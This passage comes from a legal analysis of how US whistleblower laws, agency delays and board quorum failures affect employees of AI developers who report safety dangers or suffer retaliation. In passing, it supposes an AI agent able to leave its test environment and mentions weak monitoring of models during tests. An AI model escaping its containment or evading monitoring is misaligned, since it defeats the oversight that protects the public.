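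OSHA argues that those laws have slowed its safety cases, so it would gain from the split, but it is less clear that anyone else would. In April, Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) reported that the plan carried practical risks for workers seeking remedies. The new office would have 110 employees for all its duties, and they would be learning securities and money-laundering law while handling the old cases they inherited. If Congress passed the AI bill after such a move, AI complaints would probably go to the new office too.

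### How long each law makes a worker wait

OSHA lists the filing deadlines and the rules for moving a case to court for the Labor Department laws in the first five rows of this table. The last two laws use other routes, described below.

| Law | Time to complain | When the worker can sue | Link she must show between report and punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 180 days | After 180 days without a final decision | Contributing factor |
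| Anti-Money Laundering Act | 90 days | After 180 days without a final decision | Contributing factor |
| Consumer product and food safety laws | 180 days | After 210 days without a final decision, or within 90 days of OSHA's findings | Contributing factor |
| Energy Reorganization Act (nuclear safety) | 180 days | After one year without a final decision | Contributing factor |
| Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act | 30 days | Never: only the Labor Department can sue | But-for cause |
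| Dodd-Frank Act | No agency complaint needed | At once, if she reported to the SEC before the retaliation | No special test in the statute |
| Federal contractor law, 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Three years | After a denial, or after 210 days without an order | Contributing factor |

Section 11(c) is the weakest of these laws, yet it accounts for most of OSHA's whistleblower work. It protects a worker who reports a hazard in her own workplace, and few dangers from AI models are workplace hazards. She must complain within 30 days and show that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. If the department then does nothing, she cannot sue under the law herself. A worker who reports accounting fraud may file on the same form, but she can take her case to court if the department is slow.

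The consumer product and food safety laws make a worker wait longer to sue if the agency has not ruled, but they also let her sue after it rejects her complaint, even if it does so quickly. She has 90 days from receiving OSHA's written findings to file. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, as under the AI bill, a final ruling against her within 180 days keeps her out of district court. Few AI developers make food or consumer goods, so the product and food laws would do more for staff at a company that sells a talking toy than for staff at the company that trains the model inside it. The 90-day clause would be easy to copy into an AI law.

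A worker who can't afford a federal lawsuit can instead seek an earlier hearing within the Labor Department. Under OSHA's expedited processing, a Sarbanes-Oxley complainant can ask the agency after 60 days to end its investigation and issue findings. Either side can then take the case to an administrative law judge.

### What changes when the worker goes to court

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the court considers the case de novo, meaning from the start, and since 2010 either side has been able to demand a jury. In *Stone v. Instrumentation Laboratory* (2009), David Stone had lost before an administrative law judge and had an appeal pending at the Labor Department's Review Board when he went to federal court. The district court dismissed his suit to avoid repeating the department's work. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed, because the statute gave him the right to a new case once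 180 days had passed without a final decision, however far the department had got.

This favours workers because the researcher can wait past day 180, see how her hearing goes, and leave for court if the judge rules against her. Employers can fairly complain that they have to win twice. But waiting for the board is risky for her. In the preambles to its whistleblower regulations, the Labor Department has taken the position that a worker can no longer sue once the department issues a final decision, even a late one. The AI bill leaves the same point open, and the department would presumably read it the same way.

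Under *Stone*, the earlier findings can't decide the new case, but a trial judge may admit OSHA's findings as evidence. The company's lawyers can also use the worker's testimony from the hearing to challenge what she says at trial.

The biggest protection a worker could lose by moving her case to court is preliminary reinstatement. If OSHA has ordered the company to take her back, that order will probably lapse when she leaves, because it depends on the case inside the Labor Department. She can ask the court for an injunction instead, but that is difficult to get. The Supreme Court held in *Sampson v. Murray* (1974) that lost income and damage to reputation normally don't amount to the irreparable harm an injunction requires.

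Courts may not enforce a preliminary reinstatement order, however. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), a company refused to obey OSHA's preliminary reinstatement order under Sarbanes-Oxley, and the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set aside an injunction that would have enforced it. One judge in the majority thought the courts had no power to enforce such orders, and the other thought this order had denied the company due process. A worker whose employer is willing to obey a favourable order has reason to be cautious about leaving the agency, but she has less to lose if the employer is ignoring it. This doesn't apply to nuclear cases, for which OSHA's chart lists no preliminary reinstatement.

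No public dataset appears to show whether workers do better by leaving OSHA for court. OSHA's case statistics have included a category for complaints that go to court during an investigation, but they don't record how those cases end. Outcomes inside the agency are better documented, although the best figure here is old. Common Dreams (2010) carried a release from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that wanted the programme removed from OSHA's management. The release cited an inspector general's review of more than 1,200 investigations in one year, in which workers won 2% of cases and settled another 21%. Those figures may overstate the case for court because they include weak complaints that no lawyer would have taken. Workers who leave for court will usually have found a lawyer, so even good data on court outcomes wouldn't give a clean comparison.

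### What the worker has to prove

Sarbanes-Oxley applies the airline law's contributing-factor test both at the agency and in court. Under this test, the worker must show only that the report played some part in the punishment, even if there were other reasons. The employer must then justify the punishment by clear and convincing evidence. The AI bill does not make clear whether the test applies in court.

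The Supreme Court examined this test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, said that managers on the trading desk had pressed him to slant reports that the bank was supposed to certify as independent. He told his supervisor, and UBS fired him in February 2012. He complained to the Labor Department, received no final decision within 180 days and went to court, where a jury awarded him about $900,000. The Second Circuit threw out the verdict because the trial judge hadn't told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a worker must show that the employer treated her worse because of her report, but not that it acted out of hostility or a wish for revenge.

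If a law with this test covered the three researchers OpenAI fired, they would have to show that their warnings contributed to the decision, but not that anyone at the company resented those warnings. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them for the alleged policy breach alone. Evidence that it had kept other employees who shared similar material would badly damage that defence.

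A worker who leaves a slow agency for court may still wait years for a result. In February 2025, thirteen years after UBS fired Murray, the Second Circuit vacated the verdict in his favor for the second time and ordered a new trial. This time, the court found that the trial judge had defined a contributing factor too loosely by telling jurors it was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him.

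### Can Labor Department judges still decide these cases?

Employers whose cases stay inside the department have a newer argument, based on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) couldn't use its own judges to impose civil penalties for securities fraud, because the Seventh Amendment entitled the defendant to a jury. Employers can argue that the same reasoning covers retaliation claims, which are disputes between a worker and a company over a dismissal, because juries have long decided similar disputes. However, the ruling didn't concern whistleblowers, and a retaliation award isn't a fine. The argument is strongest against damages for harms such as distress and weaker against reinstatement, which judges have traditionally ordered without a jury.

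In *Sun Valley Orchards v. Department of Labor* (2025), the Labor Department had used an administrative law judge to order a New Jersey farm to pay back wages and penalties for its treatment of foreign seasonal workers. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the farm was entitled to have a federal court decide the case. The case arose under a different law from Sarbanes-Oxley, and the decision binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. An employer there could still cite it to argue that a back-pay claim over a firing belongs in federal court.

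Another challenge concerns the rules that protect the judges from dismissal. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld those protections for Labor Department judges in *Decker Coal v. Pehringer* (2021). The Justice Department stopped defending them in February 2025, and *Trump v. Slaughter* has strengthened the president's position. If the protections fell, the judges would probably keep hearing cases, but the administration could remove them more easily. The labor secretary already has considerable influence over who serves as a judge. According to the department's budget papers, the secretary then in office had appointed or reappointed every one of them.

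These challenges are more a nuisance than a disaster for a worker who can move her case to federal court, because a trial there gives the employer the jury and independent judge that it says the Constitution requires. A worker who stays in the agency process faces a greater risk. She could win before the judge and the board after two years, only for an appeals court to rule that neither had the power to decide her case. Section 11(c) cases avoid the problem because the department has to bring them in federal court from the start.

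### Dodd-Frank, for workers who go to the SEC first

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a worker who has reported a securities violation to the SEC can sue for retaliation without first complaining to the Labor Department, so there is no waiting period. She can also recover double back pay. The AI bill copies its time limits for suing from this law. The law also covers employees of private companies. A private developer that lies to its investors may be committing securities fraud, so its employees may qualify.

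Dodd-Frank protects a worker from retaliation only if she reported to the SEC before the company punished her. Digital Realty Trust fired Paul Somers, a vice-president, after he told senior managers, but not the SEC, about suspected securities violations. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank didn't protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the commission. Somers had also missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. SEC rules now require whistleblowers to report to the commission in writing to qualify for this protection.

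The decision penalizes employees who raise a concern internally first, as most companies ask them to. The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about weak monitoring would have had no Dodd-Frank claim based on those e-mails alone, even if the company had misled investors about the same tests and then fired the two employees. An employee who sees a plausible securities violation can protect herself by writing to the SEC on the same day she writes to her manager. But most safety concerns don't involve a securities violation, and if she relies on a strained argument that investors were misled, she may not meet the requirement that her belief be reasonable.

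### Workers at companies with government contracts

Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code is the existing law that comes closest to covering AI dangers. It protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", or gross mismanagement, waste or illegality connected with a federal contract. The danger does not have to be illegal. A closely related statute, section 4701 of title 10, covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA.

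Both laws let a worker report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the federal official who oversees the contract, or a manager at her own company whose job includes investigating misconduct. So an internal e-mail can count as a report, which it can't under Dodd-Frank.

If her employer retaliates, she has three years to complain to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract. The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate and report, and the head of the agency then has 30 days to order or deny relief. She can sue in federal court if the agency denies relief, or if it has issued no order 210 days after her complaint and she hasn't delayed the case in bad faith. The inspector general can take up to 180 more days if she agrees, but agreeing can delay her right to sue.

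In court she gets a de novo case under the same contributing-factor test and can have a jury. She can sue after a refusal as well as a delay, so a hostile agency can't keep her out of court by ruling against her quickly. But the statute makes the inspector general's findings and the agency's refusal admissible, so a jury may well see them. The statute also provides no reinstatement while the investigation runs. The right to sue makes the inspector general's independence matter less. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's, and a complainant who distrusts a replacement can reach a judge in seven months.

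It is uncertain how many of an AI developer's employees the defense whistleblower law covers. The law refers to contracts and grants. In June and July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's was an "other transaction agreement", a form that Congress created so that the department could fund prototypes without an ordinary contract or grant. A company could argue that the law does not cover workers whose employer has only this kind of agreement.

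The department also made the award to OpenAI Public Sector LLC, a separate legal entity. A researcher who tests models for another OpenAI company would have to show that her employer was a contractor or subcontractor, or that a court should treat the two companies as one. Agencies also buy AI services through cloud companies and resellers, which may make the developer a subcontractor, and both laws protect subcontractors' employees. Whether a safety researcher is protected would depend largely on documents she has probably never seen.

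Even if she gets past that, the danger she reported may have nothing to do with the government's work, such as a flaw in a model the company hasn't yet sold to anyone. The wording of both statutes helps her, because they require a link to federal contracts or money for mismanagement and waste but not for danger, and the defense statute lists danger as a separate item. The company would reply that Congress was regulating federal contracting and can't have meant to cover every product a contractor makes. A court could accept either reading, so her position is much safer if the agency uses the model she is worried about.

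She must also show that the danger is substantial and specific. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a case about the same phrase in the law for federal employees, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. A tester who reports that agents can leave their test environment tonight has a strong case on all three. Someone who warns that a research direction will make models harder to control in two years is describing a serious harm, but she will struggle to show that it is likely or close enough in time. The phrase also covers only public health and safety, whereas the AI bill adds national security.

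Section 4712 also doesn't protect disclosures by employees of an intelligence agency's contractor if the disclosures concern that agency's activities or if the employees discovered the information while working on its contract. Separate rules protect some of those workers, but their complaints go to officials inside the government, and they have no comparable right to a jury trial. A developer's staff may therefore have the weakest route to court when they work on its most sensitive government projects.

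## What courts can do when an agency is late or has no quorum

A worker covered by a law with no kick-out provision, or who wants an agency to act on the danger itself, can sue the agency for taking too long. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies work, requires an agency to finish matters people bring to it "within a reasonable time". Under 5 U.S.C. 706(1), part of the same act, a court can "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

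An employee can also ask for mandamus, an older remedy in which a court orders an official to perform a duty the law gives them no choice about. She has to show a clear right to the action and no other adequate way to get it, and the judge may still refuse. Courts measure delay similarly under both remedies, so lawyers usually ask for both at once. Neither applies to state agencies, so an employee whose complaint is stuck at a California agency would ask a state court for a writ of mandate, which has similar limits.

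In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court limited section 706(1) to cases where an agency has failed to take "a discrete agency action that it is required to take". A late ruling on a retaliation complaint usually qualifies, because the Labor Department must investigate a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint and issue findings. Few laws require an agency to answer a report that a model is dangerous, so failing to answer one often doesn't qualify.

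### How late is too late

Most federal courts decide whether to order a late agency to act using six factors from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as TRAC. The Federal Communications Commission had spent years considering whether AT&T owed its customers refunds, and a consumer group asked the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to force a decision. The table applies the factors to a tester fired by a developer and to an employee who wants an agency to act on a dangerous model.

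| TRAC factor | Fired tester's retaliation complaint | Employee's report of a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take | Hurts her unless she has waited much longer than other complainants | Unclear, because agencies have no usual pace for such reports |
| A timetable in the statute can define what is reasonable | Helps her, because the law gives investigators 60 days | Rarely helps, because few laws set one |
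| Courts tolerate delay less when health and welfare are at stake | Helps a little, because she has lost her income | Helps a great deal if the model could kill people |
| The court considers the agency's competing priorities | Hurts her, because other fired workers are waiting too | Hurts her if the agency has few people who understand AI |
| The court considers whose interests the delay harms, and how badly | Helps her, because she is losing pay and perhaps her career | Helps, though most of the people at risk are strangers to the case |
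| Delay can be unreasonable without any bad motive | Helps her | Helps her |

The fourth factor often decides the case. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), a drug company asked the D.C. Circuit to make the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on its applications to sell generic drugs. Although the agency was breaking a 180-day deadline set by Congress, the court refused because moving Barr to the front of the queue would only have pushed its competitors back. The Labor Department could make the same argument about a fired tester's complaint, because nearly everyone else in OSHA's queue also claims that an employer punished them for speaking up.

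The employee would have a stronger case if she could show that the department had handled newer complaints ahead of hers, or that investigators had stopped working on it, because an order would then cause little delay for other complainants.

Courts also accept long waits. In suits over late visa decisions, where Congress has set no firm deadline, judges in Washington have often accepted delays of three years or more. The D.C. Circuit did call a delay of over six years egregious in *In re American Rivers* (2004), where federal energy regulators had ignored a petition from conservation groups. The court wrote that a reasonable time is normally weeks or months, not years, but few judges hold agencies to that. A suit over a whistleblower complaint that has waited 151 days, the average age of OSHA's open cases in September 2025, would have almost no chance.

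Where a statute has a kick-out provision, a delay suit will usually also fail because once the worker can go to district court, she has an adequate alternative to mandamus. Delay suits matter more under laws without such a provision, including the airline whistleblower law, the Clean Air Act and several other environmental laws. Under these laws, the Labor Department hears retaliation complaints, and the worker cannot move her case to district court.

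In TRAC, the court held that an appeals court that reviews an agency's final decisions should also hear complaints about the agency's delay. Appeals courts review the Labor Department's final whistleblower orders, so a fired tester whose case is delayed there would probably petition one of them directly.

### Winning an order to decide

If the employee wins, the court will normally order the agency to decide, perhaps by a set date. It will not order a decision in her favor unless the law leaves the agency no choice. In *American Rivers*, the judges gave the regulators 45 days to answer the petition and took no position on what the answer should be. In *TRAC*, the court kept the case open and made the commission report on its progress, but set no deadline for a ruling.

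A fired tester could even harm her own case by asking a court to hurry the department, because the department might respond by issuing a final order against her. On the department's reading of Sarbanes-Oxley, that order would end her right to sue in a district court. Once day 180 has passed, she should file in district court instead.

An employee who reported a dangerous model and wins a suit over the agency's delay might get an answer within weeks, but the agency could answer that it has decided to do nothing. The suit also takes time. In a district court, the government normally has 60 days just to respond to the complaint, which is longer than many of the tests a safety researcher might want to stop. A judge can act faster on a request for interim relief, but the employee would have to show that she is likely to win, which is hard to predict because courts assess delay using six factors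 with no fixed weights.

Threatening to sue may help more than winning a judgment. An agency that has merely lost track of a complaint will often decide it rather than defend the delay in court. Such cases end without a ruling, so published opinions probably understate how often suing works.

### Missed deadlines that cost the agency nothing

The 60-day limit on OSHA's investigations has very little force of its own, because courts rarely impose a penalty for a missed deadline if Congress did not write one into the law.

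In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), a statute required that the secretary of labor "shall" decide within 120 days whether someone had misused federal job-training money. The department missed the deadline and later ordered a county in Washington State to repay funds. The county argued that the department had lost its power to act. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that the public shouldn't lose its money because officials were slow, and that courts had milder ways to deal with delay, such as ordering the department to decide.

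*Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003) went further, because the deadline was a calendar date. Congress had told the Social Security commissioner to assign retired coal miners, before 1 October 1993, to companies that would pay for their health care. The commissioner assigned thousands of them late, and the Court upheld those assignments by six votes to three.

These decisions frustrate workers who are waiting, but they also protect them. If the Labor Department lost its power over a retaliation complaint on day 61, a developer could win by handing over documents slowly. For this reason, courts have treated the department's whistleblower deadlines as targets, and an award to a worker stands even when it comes years late.

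The Constitution also limits how much an agency's missed deadline can harm an employee. In *Logan v. Zimmerman Brush Company* (1982), Laverne Logan, a shipping clerk, said his employer had fired him because he had one short leg. He filed a disability complaint with an Illinois commission on time. State law gave the commission 120 days to hold a fact-finding conference, but it mistakenly scheduled the conference five days late. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that this mistake had ended Logan's claim.

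The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that Logan's right to bring the claim was a form of property, and that the state could not take it from him without a hearing just because the commission had made an error. A legislature may set reasonable deadlines for claimants, but it can't make their rights depend on whether an official schedules a proceeding on time.

An AI whistleblower law that closed a worker's complaint whenever the agency missed its deadline would therefore be unconstitutional if she had no other way to pursue the claim. *Logan* is less useful to someone whose complaint is still open. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a nine-month wait for a ruling on a dismissal was not unconstitutional in itself. A long enough delay would be unconstitutional, but the Court has never said how long that is. *Logan* also protects only claims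 that a legislature has already created, so it does not help an employee who reports a danger that no statute covers.

### Agencies that choose not to act

A late agency still owes someone a decision, but courts usually cannot review an agency's decision not to pursue a safety complaint it has considered.

The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death-row prisoners had asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection, a use the agency had never approved. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh the strength of a case against its budget and other priorities, and that a judge is poorly placed to redo that calculation. It also thought that an agency poses less of a threat to liberty when it does nothing than when it uses its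 power against someone.

The last point, that an agency coerces nobody when it declines to act, is weaker for AI, because leaving a dangerous model alone lets the developer's choices affect people who had no part in them. Judges still give the point weight, and the argument about priorities applies to AI as much as to drugs.

*Heckler* also affects workers who have lost their jobs. A worker with a Section 11(c) complaint depends on the Labor Department to sue, and the D.C. Circuit held in *Wood v. Department of Labor* (2001) that the worker cannot challenge the Department's decision not to sue. A delay suit might therefore get the worker an answer, but if the Department declines to sue, the worker's federal claim ends.

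Congress can override the presumption with a statute that limits an agency's choice, for example by requiring it to act when it finds certain facts. The Court in *Heckler* also left open whether judges could review a refusal that rested only on the agency's belief that it had no jurisdiction, or a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning the agency's duties. The jurisdiction question could matter to AI employees, who are likely to hear that a regulator has no authority over AI models. If the regulator gives that as its only reason, a court might at least decide whether it is true, though the agency could try to avoid review by also citing other priorities.

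The wilderness case adds another obstacle. Conservationists sued the Bureau of Land Management for letting people drive off-road vehicles through parts of Utah that Congress wanted kept fit for wilderness protection. The bureau had a binding duty not to impair the land but could choose how to meet it, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that a "general deficiency in compliance" is too vague for a court to correct. The Court also refused to enforce the bureau's promise, in its own land-use plan, to monitor the vehicles.

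An employee who claims that an agency is failing to keep AI safe would lose on the same ground, because she has to name a particular step that a law requires the agency to take. Even the FRONTIER Act would require few such steps, since the official it creates could ignore her report.

Under section 13(d) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an employee whom an imminent workplace danger may injure can ask a judge to order the secretary of labor to seek an injunction against the hazard, if the secretary has "arbitrarily or capriciously" failed to do so. Few federal laws give workers this power. The section covers only danger to people at their place of work, so it would help a technician in a data center with faulty wiring but not a researcher who fears that a model will harm people outside the lab.

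Anyone can also petition a federal agency to issue a rule. The agency has to respond within a reasonable time, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court confirmed that judges can review a refusal, though with great deference to the agency. A petition for a rule on monitoring AI agents during tests, sent to an agency with some authority over the subject, would be harder to ignore than a tip, but a rule would take years. Anyone who sues must also show that the agency's failure injures her in particular. A fired worker can show this if the agency fails to act on her own retaliation complaint, but an employee worried about a danger to the public often can't.

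### Boards that cannot vote

In a delay suit, a judge can order an agency to decide, but a board without a quorum cannot lawfully carry out that order.

The Merit Systems Protection Board hears federal employees' appeals of dismissals and other serious penalties, including claims that an agency punished a whistleblower. It has lost its quorum twice in the past decade. Employees of AI companies don't use the board, but the lawsuits that followed are the best evidence of what courts do when a worker's only forum stops functioning.

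The Merit Systems Protection Board has three seats and needs two members to decide cases. It had fewer than two from 7 January 2017 to 3 March 2022. According to the board's *Lack of Quorum and the Inherited Inventory*, 3,793 cases were waiting at its headquarters when new members arrived, and 3,284 of them were still there nearly seven months later. The board took about eighteen months to clear half the backlog, and it was still working through cases from before December 2019 in its 2024 fiscal year. By 31 March 2025, only nine of the old cases remained.

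The Merit Systems Protection Board lost its quorum again after President Trump dismissed one of its members, Cathy Harris. The board's *Annual Performance Report for FY 2025* (2026) dates the gap from 10 April to 27 October 2025. In the same fiscal year, mass dismissals in the federal government brought in 20,335 new appeals, four times the usual number. About 1,037 cases were pending at headquarters by the end of September. A hiring freeze had also helped reduce the staff from 183 to 163.

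While the board had no quorum, its administrative judges, who hear cases first, kept issuing decisions. A worker who lost could bypass the board by letting the judge's decision become final and appealing to a federal court. A worker who won was worse off if her agency asked the board to review the decision, because she had to wait for a quorum and could do nothing to speed it up. An agency could therefore postpone a final defeat by filing a petition for review.

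The return of a second member in October 2025 did not fix this for many whistleblowers. With only two members, the board can't decide a case if either of them steps aside. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found that this had happened in about 40% of appeals from the board's judges since the quorum returned. The acting chair, Henry Kerner, accounted for more than 100 of the 140-plus recusals. He used to run the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates whistleblower complaints before they reach the board, and nearly all his recusals were in retaliation cases. The board's spokesman said that many of the recusals came from the backlog and did not reflect the normal rate.

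When a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board steps aside, the judge's decision stands, which rarely helps the worker. The Board reports that in fiscal 2025 its judges reached the merits of 57 appeals over dismissals and similar penalties in which the worker alleged retaliation for whistleblowing, and found retaliation in none. Some of those workers may have won on other grounds, and the figure excludes claims that workers first took to the Special Counsel.

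If a board keeps deciding cases without enough members, its decisions may not stand. At the end of 2007, the National Labor Relations Board was about to fall to two of its five members. It delegated its powers to a group of three, one of whom left days later, and the remaining two decided nearly 600 cases over the next 27 months. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the two members had lacked the authority to decide them. The ruling put workers' wins in those cases in doubt, and they had to hope that a full board would rule the same way.

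Some agencies avoid the problem through their quorum rules. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business claims, a quorum is a majority of the commissioners in office who have not recused themselves. The commission can therefore act with two members, or even one. This rule also makes it less independent, since a president can leave only members of one party in place and still have a working commission.

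### Whether a broken channel still binds the worker

If the only body that can hear a claim is unable to decide it, a worker will naturally want to go to court. Judges have some freedom to allow this when courts created the exhaustion rule, which requires a claimant to finish the agency process before suing. In *McCarthy v. Madigan* (1992), the Supreme Court listed reasons to excuse a claimant from such a rule, including an indefinite delay and an agency that has prejudged the issue. Judges have far less freedom when Congress wrote the rule into a statute, as it did in most whistleblower laws.

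The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 sends most disputes between federal employees and their agencies to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and then to an appeals court. The act does not expressly bar district courts from hearing these disputes, but the Supreme Court inferred a bar from the act's structure, using a test from *Thunder Basin Coal v. Reich* (1994). A judge first asks whether Congress evidently meant the agency process to be exclusive, and then whether it meant this type of claim to go through that process. At the second step, a worker has a stronger case for going to district court if sending her to the agency would deny her any meaningful review by a court.

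Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, published the argument that Congress, which rarely lets government action escape judicial review, could not have wanted the president to be able to cancel federal employees' rights by disabling the board that enforces them.

The National Association of Immigration Judges challenged a rule that required immigration judges to get permission before speaking publicly about their work. A district court dismissed the case, holding that it belonged with the Merit Systems Protection Board under the Civil Service Reform Act. In June 2025, in *National Association of Immigration Judges v. Owen*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit agreed that the act covered the dispute but noted that the board had no quorum and the Special Counsel's post was vacant. It told the district judge to consider whether these events had "so undermined"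 the act that its bar on district court suits "no longer controls", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *4th Circuit gives immigration judges chance to bypass administrative process*.

The ruling ordered an inquiry into whether the system still worked as Congress had intended, which no court had tried before in such a case, but it did not let the association sue. In November the full Fourth Circuit voted nine to six against rehearing the case. In December the Supreme Court refused the government's request to suspend the ruling because the government had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm (Howe, 2025, *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration's request in dispute over immigration judges*).

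Workers had reason to hope at that point, but five months later, on 26 May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit in *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges* without hearing argument. The association had conceded that Congress meant to send covered claims to the board, and had argued only that its own claims were not covered. The Fourth Circuit had raised the question of the board's condition on its own, without giving either side a chance to address it. Courts are supposed to decide the case that the parties bring, so the justices sent this one back.

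The Court did not decide whether a board that can't function keeps its exclusive jurisdiction, so a worker who raises the question properly can still argue that it doesn't. But Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, wrote separately to reject the Fourth Circuit's reasoning as well as its procedure. He quoted a 1943 decision, "Conditions may have changed, but the statute has not." In his view, only Congress can let workers go to district court instead, however badly the board is working.

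Vladeck wrote in *Justice Barrett's Vote in Margolin* that Justice Barrett's decision to join one other justice was an ominous sign for workers in similar cases, because her vote so often decides them. Two justices are not a majority, and the other seven did not state their views. Still, a lawyer would be rash to build a case on the Fourth Circuit's theory now.

That court then dismissed the association's suit without prejudice, so the immigration judges can still try the administrative process. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Fourth Circuit Dismisses Challenge to Government Policy Silencing Immigration Judges*, the institute filed the suit for the association in 2020. After six years and two appeals, nobody had ruled on whether the speech rule was lawful.

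Other federal employees did get into district court in 2026 with a different argument. Maurene Comey, a prosecutor in New York, was dismissed in July 2025 under Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power. Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, a district court ruling of 28 April, held that the civil service act requires employees to go to the board only for dismissals made under the act. The government had relied on the Constitution instead, so Comey could sue in district court. A judge in Virginia had reached the same result two weeks earlier for Mary Comans, a senior official at the federal disaster agency. In her case, the government had told the board that the board had no jurisdiction, then told the court that she had to go to the board.

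Neither ruling depended on the board's lack of members, so *Margolin* did not undo them. They are also of little use to someone at an AI company, because a private employer can't invoke Article II, and it can't take a retaliation claim outside a whistleblower statute by giving a different reason for the firing.

For an employee with a claim at a federal agency, the wording of the statute matters more than whether the agency is functioning. Without a kick-out provision, she would have to persuade a court to infer a right to move her claim there that Congress didn't write into the statute. A law could also let employees go to court as soon as an agency loses its quorum.

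### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Boards are now more likely to lose their quorums. In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A district court ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case.

The Supreme Court ruled against Rebecca Slaughter by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the limits on removing FTC commissioners violate the Constitution. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which Congress had relied on for 90 years when setting up independent agencies. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies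 long considered independent* (2026) notes that the majority's examples of bodies that may differ included courts and the Federal Reserve, but not the agency that handles job discrimination.

The D.C. Circuit had already held in *Harris v. Bessent*, in December 2025, that a president can remove members of the Merit Systems Protection Board and the labor board at will. After *Slaughter*, those members are unlikely to regain their protection against removal, and the Senate may take months to confirm a replacement for any member a president removes.

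The Fourth Circuit worried about this in *Owen* because it thought Congress had closed the district courts to federal employees on the understanding that an independent board would hear their cases. *Slaughter* makes that worry more realistic, but it gives workers no new legal argument. Thomas had answered the point a month earlier by saying that judges may not rewrite a scheme to match what Congress might have wanted if it had known the limits on removal were invalid.

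*Slaughter* matters more for an employee who takes a safety concern to a commission than for one who brings a retaliation claim to the Labor Department, since the president could always dismiss the secretary of labor. For example, an employee might tell the FTC that her company is lying to customers about its safety tests. The president can now dismiss at will the commissioners who decide whether to investigate, and may be close to the company or in a public fight with it.

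### State boards as substitutes

New York and California tried to solve the federal labor board's quorum problem themselves. An AI-lab employee could need the states' help, because the board is usually the only place to take a dispute over workers' right to act together. The three researchers OpenAI fired might argue that they were exercising this right in their Signal messages. OpenAI could answer that worries about future AI systems do not concern working conditions. Only the board could settle this dispute, and it would need a quorum to do so.

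New York's S. 8034A covered union elections and unfair-labor-practice cases that the federal board was not handling. California's AB 288 addressed agency failure more explicitly. According to Fisher Phillips' *Federal Court Blocks California's Attempt to Oversee Labor Disputes*, the state board could take over if the federal board lacked a quorum, lost its independence, had long delays or was otherwise unable to act.

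Both laws faced an obstacle in *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), in which the Supreme Court barred states from regulating conduct that the federal labor act even arguably protects or prohibits. Amazon and the federal board both sued New York, and Judge Eric Komitee provisionally blocked its law in November 2025. The state had argued that the board's troubles were unique circumstances that justified an exception. According to Labor Relations Update's *Halted Federal Judge Stops Enforcement of New York's NLRB Trigger Bill* (2025), the judge rejected that argument because the Supreme Court has never recognized such an exception, and because Congress, when it required a quorum, must have foreseen that the board might lose it.

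Like Thomas in *Margolin*, Komitee treated the agency's breakdown as a problem for Congress to fix. His inference is open to doubt, because Congress may have expected brief vacancies without imagining that a president would remove members and leave the board unable to act for months.

The federal court's block on New York State's effort to replace the NLRB became permanent on 20 July 2026, according to *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins New York State's Effort to Replace the NLRB* (Eron and Gruttadaurio, 2026). New York agreed that the judgment applies to every employer, not only Amazon, and the NLRB then dropped its own suit.

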